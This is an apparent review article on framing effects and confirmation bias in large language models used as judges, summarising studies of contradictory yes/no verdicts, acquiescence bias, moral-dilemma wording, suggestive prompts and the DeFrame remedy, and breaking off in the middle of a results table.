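# Framing effects and confirmation bias in the judgements of large language models

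## Framing and confirmation bias in people and in language models

Companies and researchers use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to sort complaints, grade answers, review changes to code, and judge whether another model's output is harmful. A framing effect is a systematic change in such judgements when the wording of the request changes but the material being judged does not. Confirmation bias, in psychology, means seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a belief one already has. Both terms come from the study of people, and papers on language models do not always use them in their original sense.

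*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, gave two incompatible verdicts on the same chatbot response. The chatbot was responding to a request in pursuit of a prohibited goal, a video game that glorifies war and violence against civilians. When the researchers asked whether the response provided actionable, concrete guidance towards the goal, GPT-5 answered yes and pointed to the response's realistic missions, its weapons and its morally ambiguous protagonist. When they asked whether the same response avoided such guidance, GPT-5 again answered yes, saying that the response was generic and contained no concrete steps.

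A reader can tell that one of those answers is wrong without deciding whether the response is harmful. In a second example from the same paper, about a plan to steal from a charity, GPT-5 answered no to both questions, on the grounds that the response was too vague to count as guidance and too specific to count as avoiding it. Hwang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that such contradictions occur, but not how common they are.

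### What a model's judgement consists of

The prompt is the input to the model. In the war-game case, it began with a general instruction to act as a strict safety evaluator and think step by step, followed by the question, the goal, the original request and the chatbot's response. The last three are the item, which is the material the model judges. The rest of the prompt is the frame, and the researchers changed only a few words of it between the two versions.

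The prompt also required GPT-5 to write one sentence of rationale and then "Yes" or "No", and the researchers scored only the final word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no answer combines the verdict, the word that expresses it, and that word's position in the list of options. GPT-5's double yes could therefore come from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, to favour the word "yes", or to choose the option listed first. Its double no in the charity case is evidence that none of these tendencies is constant.

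To produce an answer, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software converts the scores into probabilities. With scores *z* and a setting called temperature, *T*, the probability of token *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

The software then samples a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" scores half a point above "No" under one wording and half a point below it under another. At temperature 1, the share of yes answers over many runs falls from about 62 to about 38 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, and the same small shift turns every yes into a no. A single reversed verdict can reflect a large change in the scores, a tiny change near a tie, or chance in the sampling. Hwang and colleagues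 set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but Huang notes that some newer models accept only the default of 1.

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A rationale can therefore influence the verdict that follows it, and an earlier answer can influence a later one if it is still in the conversation. A model that judges the same item in two separate conversations normally has no record of its first verdict to be consistent with.

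The scores depend on training. A model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. In a common version, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. If raters reward agreement, the model can learn to lean towards it, and rewards for caution could make it lean towards refusing or answering "no". Hwang and colleagues mention instruction tuning and alignment methods as possible sources of a judge's leanings, but their experiments compare finished models and cannot isolate the effect of either.

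### Framing in people

In the standard example of framing, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose A and 28 per cent chose B. A second group of 155 read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose C, and 78 per cent chose D.

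Programmes A and C are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. All four have an expected 200 survivors. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other description (72 minus 22 per cent).

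Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their theory of choice under risk. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. If the square root is used to illustrate this diminishing value, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain option is more attractive. In the loss version, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are lower than the stated probabilities when those are moderate or high. If value and weight were both linear, the description would make no difference.

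A preference that depends on how the options are described violates invariance, a criterion of rational choice in Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). People can satisfy it by choosing the certain programme in both versions or the gamble in both.

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that researchers had been using one name for several phenomena, and proposed a typology:

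- In **risky-choice framing**, as in the disease problem, the options differ in risk and the description presents their outcomes as gains or as losses. The measure is how often people take the gamble.
- In **attribute framing** there is no gamble. The description states one property of a thing either positively or by its complement, such as beef that is 75 per cent lean or 25 per cent fat, and people rate the thing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) turns this into a recipe for testing models: give a percentage *v* in one version and 1 − *v* of the opposite quality in the other, and compare the ratings on a seven-point scale.
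- In **goal framing** a message urges some action, and stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by failing to act. A conference can advertise a discount for early registration or a penalty for late registration. The measure is how many people do as the message urges.

The war-game case fits none of these exactly. Like attribute framing, it uses a quality and its complement, but it changes the question rather than the description of the item. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and use "framing" in an operational sense, to mean rewording by negation. The cases also differ in what counts as a mistake. The disease problem has no correct answer, so the only possible mistake is inconsistency between the two choices. But whether a response contains concrete guidance does have a correct answer once the criterion is clear, so a judge can be consistent under both wordings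 and still be wrong.

The meaning of "frame" has also shifted. For Tversky and Kahneman, a decision frame is the decision-maker's own conception of the acts and outcomes, which depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's habits, norms and characteristics. In work on language models, the frame is usually a piece of the prompt, because that is what an experimenter can vary. The older definition allows for people resisting a formulation, which they sometimes do. In their review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing powerful but hold that its effects are not inevitable, since anyone can reframe an issue.

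### Confirmation bias in people

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". The experiments Nickerson reviews also include a third form, selective recall, which this definition does not mention.

Biased search means looking mainly where a favoured hypothesis predicts success. Peter Wason's rule-discovery task is the classic demonstration, and studies of interviewing provide a more everyday one. Participants who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions that an extrovert would answer with yes. An introvert would have given much the same answer to some of those questions, but the interviewers still took the answers as evidence that the stranger was an extrovert.

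In biased interpretation, people read the same evidence differently depending on what they already believe. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson describes, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a high socioeconomic background rated her abilities above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a low one rated them below it.

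The third form concerns memory. In studies by Deanna Kuhn, children and young adults who had to recall their theories and the related evidence often remembered the two as more consistent than they were. Some misremembered the evidence and others the theory. People also recall more reasons for their own side of a controversy, although Nickerson notes that they may hold the position because more reasons for it come to mind.

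Several of these findings stem from the same error, which is to ignore how probable an observation would be if the hypothesis were false. How far an observation *D* should raise confidence in a hypothesis *H* depends on the likelihood ratio, *p*(*D*|*H*) / *p*(*D*|not *H*). Suppose nine in ten harmful responses about war games mention weapons, and nine in ten harmless ones do too. The ratio is 1, so a mention of weapons is no evidence either way, but a judge who checks only the first figure will see strong support for harm. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom argued in 1983 that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias amounts to this neglect of the second figure, which requires no wish to protect a belief. Nickerson distinguishes motivated bias, in defence of a belief that someone wants to keep, from bias in people with no stake in the answer. He reserves the term "confirmation bias" mainly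 for selectivity that people do not notice in themselves, as opposed to the deliberate selectivity of a lawyer building a one-sided case.

These accounts of confirmation bias assume someone who holds a hypothesis, but many papers on language models use the term when the hypothesis comes from the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune: Confirmation Bias in Agent-as-a-judge* (2026), for example, studies a model that inspects another system's work after reading a note asserting a verdict on it. Nickerson's review describes a closer match for that situation. People who answer questions tend to go along with whatever hypothesis the questioner seems to have, so an interviewer looking for an extrovert gets a yes from introverts too. The writer of the prompt is like the interviewer, and the model is like the person answering.

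### Four ways to move one verdict

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a test of how question wording affects models, includes an item that helps to distinguish these influences. Someone wants to bring a small-claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed for good, and asks whether to name the head office or a regional one. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts, though it is easy to mislabel as "consumer". A fairly neutral prompt would list the four categories (consumer, courts, employment and torts) and ask which applies. The table gives illustrative wordings for four changes to this prompt that could alter the verdict while the person's message stays the same.

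| Influence | What the prompt contains | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | "Is this a courts question?" in one version, "Is this something other than a courts question?" in the other | Framing effect between equivalent frames |
| Suggested conclusion | "Given how the shop treated its customer, is this a consumer question?" | Effect of a suggestive prompt, which many papers call confirmation bias |
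| The model's own earlier answer | The model's first reply, "consumer", followed by further details and a request for a final label | Confirmation bias in the psychological sense, if the model reads the details in favour of its first reply |
| The user's stated belief | "I'm fairly sure this is a consumer matter. Which category applies?" | Sycophancy, if the model moves further than the evidence warrants |

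Only the equivalent rewording guarantees an error whenever the model gives the same answer to both versions, because neither version adds information and the correct answer to one determines the correct answer to the other. The two questions must be complementary. "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" are not, because a message can concern both or neither.

A suggested conclusion and a user's belief may point to the same label, but the suggestive prompt proposes "consumer" without anyone claiming to believe it. In the last row a person does believe it, and that belief may carry information. If the user is a lawyer who has seen the whole file, some movement towards the user's view is reasonable. A model that repeats its own earlier answer when it has received no new information is simply being consistent. The bias would show in how the model treats further details,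 for example if it passed over a line about filing deadlines that it would have counted towards "courts" in a fresh conversation.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. A yes/no question has to name one of its options, as Kim and colleagues observe, so even the plainest version gives the model a candidate answer. They also use "framing effect" more broadly, for leading premises as well as reworded questions, and distinguish it from sycophancy, which they treat as a response to social pressure. Ordinary requests often mix the influences. "We agreed this was a consumer issue, right?" contains a suggestion, a user's belief and a claim about the model's earlier answer, so if the verdict changes, a researcher cannot tell from the result which of them caused the change.

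The names in the last column describe patterns in answers and do not imply that a model reaches those answers as a person would. Prospect theory explains responses to the disease problem by how people value gains and losses, and Nickerson's motivated bias requires a belief that someone wants to keep. A model can produce the same patterns without either, perhaps because it learned from text in which people reason that way. Huang calls the findings on yes/no answers behavioural and warns that a bias towards the word "yes" is not necessarily a tendency to agree with the claim in the question. Kim and colleagues go further, describing the model as "genuinely reasoning from a false presupposition", but they limited answers to their legal, medical and financial questions to eight or sixteen tokens, which leaves almost no reasoning to inspect.

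Even a written rationale does not establish what caused the answer. Hwang and colleagues read GPT-5's contradictory explanations of the war-game verdicts as rationalisation after the fact, but their prompt required the rationale before the answer. The output does not show whether the wording fixed the answer before GPT-5 wrote either part, or steered the rationale, which then led to the answer.

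## Equivalent questions that receive different answers

Pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?", are the strictest test of framing. A judge that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once, so its rate of contradiction sets a minimum for its error rate. If a judge contradicts itself on 10 per cent of items, at least 5 per cent of all its answers are wrong, and more if it is consistently wrong about other items. This assumes that an item either has the property or lacks it. When a text is borderline and the criterion gives no clear answer, a contradiction shows only that the judge applied a different threshold to each question.

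### Contradictions in fourteen judges

Hwang and colleagues ran this test on 14 models from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families. They used four tasks that developers often give to LLM judges, which are language models that grade or classify text, including other models' output. Each model judged every item under both wordings. The table's last column shows the share of items with the same answer to both questions, averaged over the 14 judges.

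| Task | Items | First question | Second question | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of an answer | 1,000 | Is it truthful? | Is it not truthful? | 25% |
| Jailbreak detection (whether a chatbot helped with a prohibited goal) | 300 | Did it provide concrete guidance? | Did it avoid concrete guidance? | 25% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is it toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | 18% |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is it correct? | Is it incorrect? | 17% |

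Some pairs are closer to exact opposites than others. A response with one vague tip arguably neither provides concrete guidance nor fully avoids it, which may be one reason jailbreak detection produced so many contradictions.

Hwang and colleagues compute two numbers from the answers. Inconsistency is the share of items with "yes" to both questions (YY) plus the share with "no" to both (NN). Acquiescence bias is the share of "yes" among all answers, minus 50 per cent, because a consistent judge says "yes" exactly once per pair. In symbols:

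inconsistency = YY + NN

acquiescence bias = (YY − NN) / 2

Suppose a judge assesses 100 items and answers "yes" to both questions for 8 of them and "no" to both for 2. Its inconsistency is 10 per cent. Each of the other 90 items gets one "yes", so there are 90 + 16 = 106 "yes" answers out of 200, or 53 per cent, and the acquiescence bias is +3 points. If the judge had instead answered "yes" to both questions for 5 items and "no" to both for 5, its inconsistency would still be 10 per cent, but its bias would be zero. A bias near zero therefore does not show that a judge is consistent.

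| Judge (B = billions of parameters) | Inconsistency, average of four tasks | Acquiescence bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself on half the items, and one that always gave the same answer would do so on all of them. LLaMA 3.2 1B gave the same answer to both grammar questions for 92 per cent of the sentences, so replacing "correct" with "incorrect" rarely changed its answer. Larger models generally contradicted themselves less often, but Qwen 2.5 14B did so on 71 per cent of the toxicity items, compared with 6 per cent for the 7B version.

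Random sampling explains little of this. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times with identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8 per cent of items, compared with 5.7 per cent when the wording changed. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 32 of the 300 jailbreak items, so the war-game verdicts were not a rare accident. Average accuracy can hide such failures. Kim and colleagues found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across phrasings.

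The direction of the bias differed between model families. All four LLaMA models leaned towards "yes", all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no", and the Qwen models were split. These leanings were small in the stronger judges. GPT-4o's leaning of −0.6 points means it gave about 38 more double "no" pairs than double "yes" pairs among 3,300 items. After subtracting each model's overall leaning, Hwang and colleagues also found differences between tasks, with more "yes" answers in grammar and toxicity and more "no" answers in jailbreak detection and truthfulness.

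### Misreading the question or agreeing with it

Negation is hard to process, and a judge that overlooks the "non-" in "non-toxic" answers the first question twice, so it contradicts itself even if it has no preference for agreeing. The table compares two imaginary judges that assess 100 texts, half of them toxic. Each judge is right about 90 texts under both wordings and has trouble with the other 10, of which 5 are toxic.

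| | Overlooks "non-" on 10 texts | Says "yes" to either question on 10 texts |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both | 5 | 10 |
| "No" to both | 5 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 10% | 10% |
| Acquiescence bias | 0 | +5 points |
| Errors on "Is it toxic?" | 0 | 5 |
| Errors on "Is it non-toxic?" | 10 | 5 |

A judge that misreads negation and a judge that prefers to agree can both answer a plain question and its negated version inconsistently. Accuracy under each wording can distinguish them, because misreading the negation lowers accuracy only on the negated question, while a preference for agreeing lowers it on both. Hwang and colleagues do not report accuracy by wording, so their results do not show how much of the inconsistency comes from misreading.

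Their acquiescence measure can distinguish a bias towards "yes" from misreading only if the test set is balanced. If 80 of the 100 texts were toxic, a judge that overlooked "non-" on a representative 10 would answer "yes" to both questions for 8 toxic texts and "no" to both for 2 non-toxic ones. Its share of "yes" answers would be 53 per cent, as in the earlier example, even though it had no bias towards "yes". Hwang and colleagues balanced the truthfulness and toxicity sets but do not describe the grammar set as balanced. If most of its sentences are grammatical, misreading alone could produce some of the apparent bias towards "yes" in that task.

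In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two options ("Valid" or "Void"), another asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and a third asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, an effect Braun puts at around 10 per cent, but Braun concluded that the models, in English, tend to answer "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

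That conclusion depends on a questionable baseline. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares how often a model answered "no" with how often it had chosen the second option, "Void". But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "Valid". GPT-4o had chosen the first option, "Valid", 2,129 times out of 3,394, so to be consistent it needed to answer "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also gave too few "no" answers. If the "agree" and "disagree" questions are treated as a pair, as Hwang and colleagues would do, these four models lean towards "yes" by 10 to 15 points, and GPT-4o leans towards "no" by about one.

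Randomly misreading "disagree" as "agree" cannot explain all of these results. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to the "agree" question 38 per cent of the time. It would have answered "yes" to the "disagree" question 62 per cent of the time if it had read every "disagree" correctly, 38 per cent if it had read every one as "agree", and somewhere in between if it had misread some at random. The actual figure was 92 per cent. The Mistral model also fell outside its range, but the other three fell inside theirs, so misreading could still explain their results. A bias towards "yes" does not fully explain the results either, because all five models rejected the statement more often under both of these wordings than when they chose between two options. The two-option question always listed "Valid" or its equivalent first, and a preference for the first option could account for part of that difference.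 Braun also tried only one prompt for each form.

Models can lean towards "yes" or "no" even when a question has no negation to misread. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inferences to check, such as whether someone who will probably come to a party might come to it. Some questions contained no negation, and the correct answer was "yes" for some of these and "no" for others, but most models favoured one word regardless of the logic. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on the "yes" items and the "no" items, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 points between questions with the same logical content but different forms of negation. Some of that gap may be a reasonable response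 to English usage, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to say "yes".

Open questions offer another check, because a model cannot favour "yes" when answering them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests whether a model gives the same answer to a question and its negated version, as it would if it had overlooked the negation.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct and, in another version, whether it was incorrect. They measured how well the models separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). When the question asked whether the answer was incorrect, the models' own verdicts reached only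 0.665. The researchers then fitted a simple predictor to the numbers the network computes just before it writes its verdict, and removed from the predictor the directions in which those numbers change with the instruction. This predictor reached 0.802 on the same question, close to the 0.815 that the predictor without this removal reached when the question asked whether the answer was correct.

The models had therefore kept most of the information they needed but failed to turn it into the right word. This also happened without negation. When Jang and colleagues kept the question positive but required "No" to mean "correct", the verdicts were even worse, at 0.617. The verdicts got worse in the combinations of model and dataset where the model did not apply the reversal. That is closer to ignoring an instruction than to a tendency to agree, although it leaves the user with the same contradictory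 verdicts.

### Approving and opposing in moral dilemmas

A question can be reworded so that "yes" means what "no" meant before, without adding a negative word. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on dilemmas such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report unethical practices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models tended to answer "no" to both versions of a question, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice. Wording also influenced people somewhat, but they did not systematically favour "yes" or "no". The same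 pattern appeared in a second study with 474 new participants and in a third that used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A "no" to "Should I report my employer?" fits both this preference and a tendency to answer "no", and only asking the reversed question can distinguish them.

In the fourth study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed the yes-no bias, but the version without chat training and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chat training introduced or amplified the bias, and that an inability to parse negation is probably not the whole problem. But the comparison is not conclusive, because a model that answered almost at random would also show no bias.

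Huang then tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several reasoning settings, on 20 dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Approving and opposing are weaker opposites than "toxic" and "non-toxic", since someone undecided can honestly say "no" to both, though not "yes" to both. Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a tendency to favour "no" or avoid "yes", and −0.21 from a tendency to favour the option printed last.

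To find out whether any model preferred affirming the question itself, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their meaning and order so that preferences for a particular label or position would cancel out. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study. Its bias in the ordinary yes/no test was only −0.08, apparently because the answer words biased it in the opposite direction. The preference for affirming is the closest result so far to a preference for agreeing, but Huang cautions that it does not imply deference to a user, because no user in the experiment expressed a view. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the choice of labels can also affect answers, since changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter moral choices.

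The contradictions clustered in dilemmas where the model had no strong view. Huang describes this with

*p*± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)),

where *θ* is how far the model favours a course of action on a separate graded scale, *m* is the push from the frame, and *s* is how gradually the verdict changes near a tie. The two signs stand for the two versions of the question. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1. For an evenly balanced dilemma (*θ* = 0), the model chooses the action 88 per cent of the time under one version and 12 per cent under the other. For a clear case (*θ* = 0.8), it chooses the action more than 99 per cent of the time under both. A judge can therefore have a low inconsistency rate because the frame barely affects it, or because the test contains few close calls.

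Reasoning reduced the largest surface effects but did not remove them. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved towards zero by 0.70. Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. Its ordinary yes/no bias hardly changed, so the usual test would not have detected the improvement.

### Sums, votes and lives saved

Framing can also change answers to arithmetic problems. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of small word problems, such as how long two people spend cleaning in a week. They asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. They added cues containing the word "more", "less" or "equal", either as a direct question or as a remark such as "Person A often spends more", at the start or the end of the prompt. With the neutral versions, this gave 14 prompts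 per problem. A remark about someone's habits adds a claim, so it is a suggestion rather than an equivalent question, but none of the cues changes the arithmetic.

The researchers measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under the neutral prompt, but a cue containing the word "equal" raised their rate to as much as 94 per cent. A cue could also increase the opposite answer. With the cue at the start, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 26 per cent of cases under the neutral prompt and in 51 per cent after a remark containing "less". If the remark said that Person A spends less, a model might reasonably infer that Person B spends more, so the remark's content, rather than the word "less", could have caused this error.

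Asking the models to reason freely first brought most error rates below 30 per cent. When the models had to put their reasoning and answer into separate fields, they often calculated correctly but then chose the wrong label. For example, a model might find that Person B spent more and then correctly write that Person A spent less, although the expected label describes Person B. Counting this as an arithmetic error would exaggerate the effect of framing on the calculation.

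The largest shift in this group comes from a vote about survival. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose option A or B, 20 times under each of two wordings. In the first wording, anyone who chose A would survive, and those who chose B would die if less than 50 per cent of people chose B. Only 4.3 per cent of responses were B. In the second, those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The share of B responses rose to 68.8 per cent. Excluding refusals and other unusable responses, the shares were 4.5 and 76.5 per cent. The Claude models chose A 210 times and never B under the first wording, and B 200 times and never A under the second. DeepSeek's models chose B 25 per cent of the time under the first wording and 35 per cent under the second, a difference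 that could be chance.

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but they do not quite match. The second leaves an exact tie undefined, which hardly matters in a large population. More importantly, the first states that A is safe, while readers of the second must infer it. The second also does not specify who takes part, whereas the first requires every living human to vote.

Even if the two wordings were perfectly equivalent, choosing differently under each would not be a contradiction, because the best choice depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads wording that presents B as the way for all to survive, more people will probably choose B, which makes choosing B less dangerous. The experiment shows that wording can have a very large influence on a choice, but it does not prove that either choice was a mistake.

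The share choosing B shifted less in responses with visible reasoning, from 0.3 to 25 per cent, than in the rest, where it went from 5 to 81 per cent. Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so differences between models may explain part of this. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result by Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. Its experiment let six models that answer directly open cards with more details about a safe option and a gamble. The extra information shrank the gap between gain and loss wording in most models. But in the balanced comparison, the gap was within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, while 10 still showed an effect and 6 were inconclusive. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk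 partly because of a general move towards the safe option.

### Social-bias tests and the DeFrame remedy

Wording can also change whether a model appears prejudiced. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) defines framing disparity as a model's bias score under positive wording minus its score under negative wording. One of its tests used BBQ, a set of short scenarios about people from different social groups, in the versions that leave out the information needed to answer. The correct answer is therefore always "unknown", and a positive score means that the model answered with a stereotype instead. On questions about disability, LLaMA 3.2 3B scored −13.3 under positive wording and +28.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. In a second test, which used prompts about stereotypes, the models gave more harmful responses under positive wording.

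A third test used yes/no decisions about people. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men under the positive wording (+0.215) and men over non-binary people under the negative wording (−0.247). A constant tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain this reversal, because the score compares two groups under the same wording, which cancels out any such tendency.

Not all the pairs are strictly equivalent. The paper's opening example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but someone could accept one and reject the other. Framing disparity compares average scores instead of pairs of answers, so a model that is equally prejudiced under both wordings has a disparity of zero.

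The remedy, DeFrame, is a sequence of prompts. The model first answers the question as written, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. It uses both versions to draft a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and revises its first answer using that guideline. This takes four model calls per question instead of one. Across eight models, DeFrame cut framing disparity on BBQ by 92 per cent on average and bias by 93 per cent. Other prompting methods also lowered average bias, but the gap between wordings often remained.

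"Unknown" was the correct answer to every BBQ question in this test, so any instruction that makes a model more cautious would reduce both figures. The harmful-response test is less open to this objection, and the gains there were smaller. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the gap between wordings fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points when the model only revised its answer, to 1.9 with a guideline, and to 1.7 when the model also considered the opposite framing. This last step helped much more on the BBQ disability questions, where it reduced the gap from 3.4 to 0.2 points, but it changed the gap by only about 0.2 points or less on gender and race.

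## Prompts that suggest the answer

Unlike pairs of opposite questions, suggestive prompts have no built-in check. To show that a suggestion caused a mistake, a researcher needs to know the right answer and how the model performs without the suggestion.

### Naming a conclusion and presupposing one

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it usually survives when the sentence is negated. "The shop's breach of contract was deliberate" and "The shop's breach of contract was not deliberate" both presuppose a breach. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give an example about the flavour enhancer MSG. A model can fully answer "Has MSG been scientifically proven to be harmful to humans in small doses?" with "no". If the question starts with "Why has MSG been", it presupposes that small doses have been proven harmful. Any direct answer accepts this, so the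 model has to reject that premise to be accurate.

In a third version, the user asks what evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful. This question presupposes only that some evidence exists, and a one-sided answer may be what the user wants. Kim and Torr accept this, but they see a problem when the user really wants to decide whether to keep using MSG.

Kim and Torr call the acceptance of such premises confirmation bias because people show that bias in how they ask questions. Someone who suspects MSG asks about its harms, the model lists harms, and the person becomes more confident. The exchange favours the person's existing belief even if the model has none. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), who studied opinions stated by users in *Confirming Our Biases?*, also specify that the term does not mean models hold beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen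 and Hage-Youssef (2026) contrast Nickerson's definition with the newer one, under which a model reinforces a prompt's assumptions even when the available information does not support them. The condition about support excludes cases where a model accepts a well-supported suggestion, which is not a mistake.

### Leading questions and leading premises in FramingQA

Kim and colleagues designed FramingQA to compare suggestions in a question with suggestions in a premise attached to it. It has 756 contexts: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 in simulated robotics. For each one, domain experts decided the correct answer, chose plausible wrong options and recorded a reason for each option. A language model then drafted different wordings, and the experts accepted or rejected them. The suggestion can appear in three places:

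- **In the question.** "Is this a consumer question?"
- **In a premise.** The prompt offers a reason for choosing one option, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop.
- **In both.** "Given the customer's dissatisfaction, is this a consumer question?"

The full set, including paraphrases, contained 54,756 questions. Nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions on law, finance and medicine.

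The message about suing a national chain, whose correct category is "courts", shows how the yes/no format works. In the example that Kim and colleagues give, the model answers "yes" to all four of these versions:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes |
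| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four answers are right, and a judge that always said "yes" or always said "no" would do equally well. Across all the yes/no questions, the nine models averaged 52 to 61 per cent correct, barely better than such a judge. The awkward negated form may explain some of the errors. "No" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean that the statement is wrong, but people also say "No, it isn't" to agree.

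A more serious problem is that the versions with a misleading premise penalise correct categorisation. In one, the model must say whether a message is a courts question, based on the customer's dissatisfaction with a shop that has closed. The answer key requires "no", presumably because dissatisfaction is a poor reason for choosing "courts". But the message is about courts, so a model that ignores the poor reason and answers "yes" gets no credit. These items make up 14 per cent of the yes/no questions, so a judge that categorised every text correctly but ignored the premises could score no more than 86 per cent.

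The multiple-choice format is easier to interpret because it has no negated versions and allows a neutral question that asks only which of four options applies. The models scored 55 to 62 per cent on the neutral question. Averaged over the three positions where a suggestion could appear, they scored 70 to 90 per cent when the wording favoured the correct option and 48 to 62 per cent when it favoured a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored one or two percentage points higher than on the neutral question even when the wording favoured a wrong option.

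These averages conceal a large difference between leading questions and leading premises. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Question names correct option | Question names wrong option | Premise supports correct option | Premise supports wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
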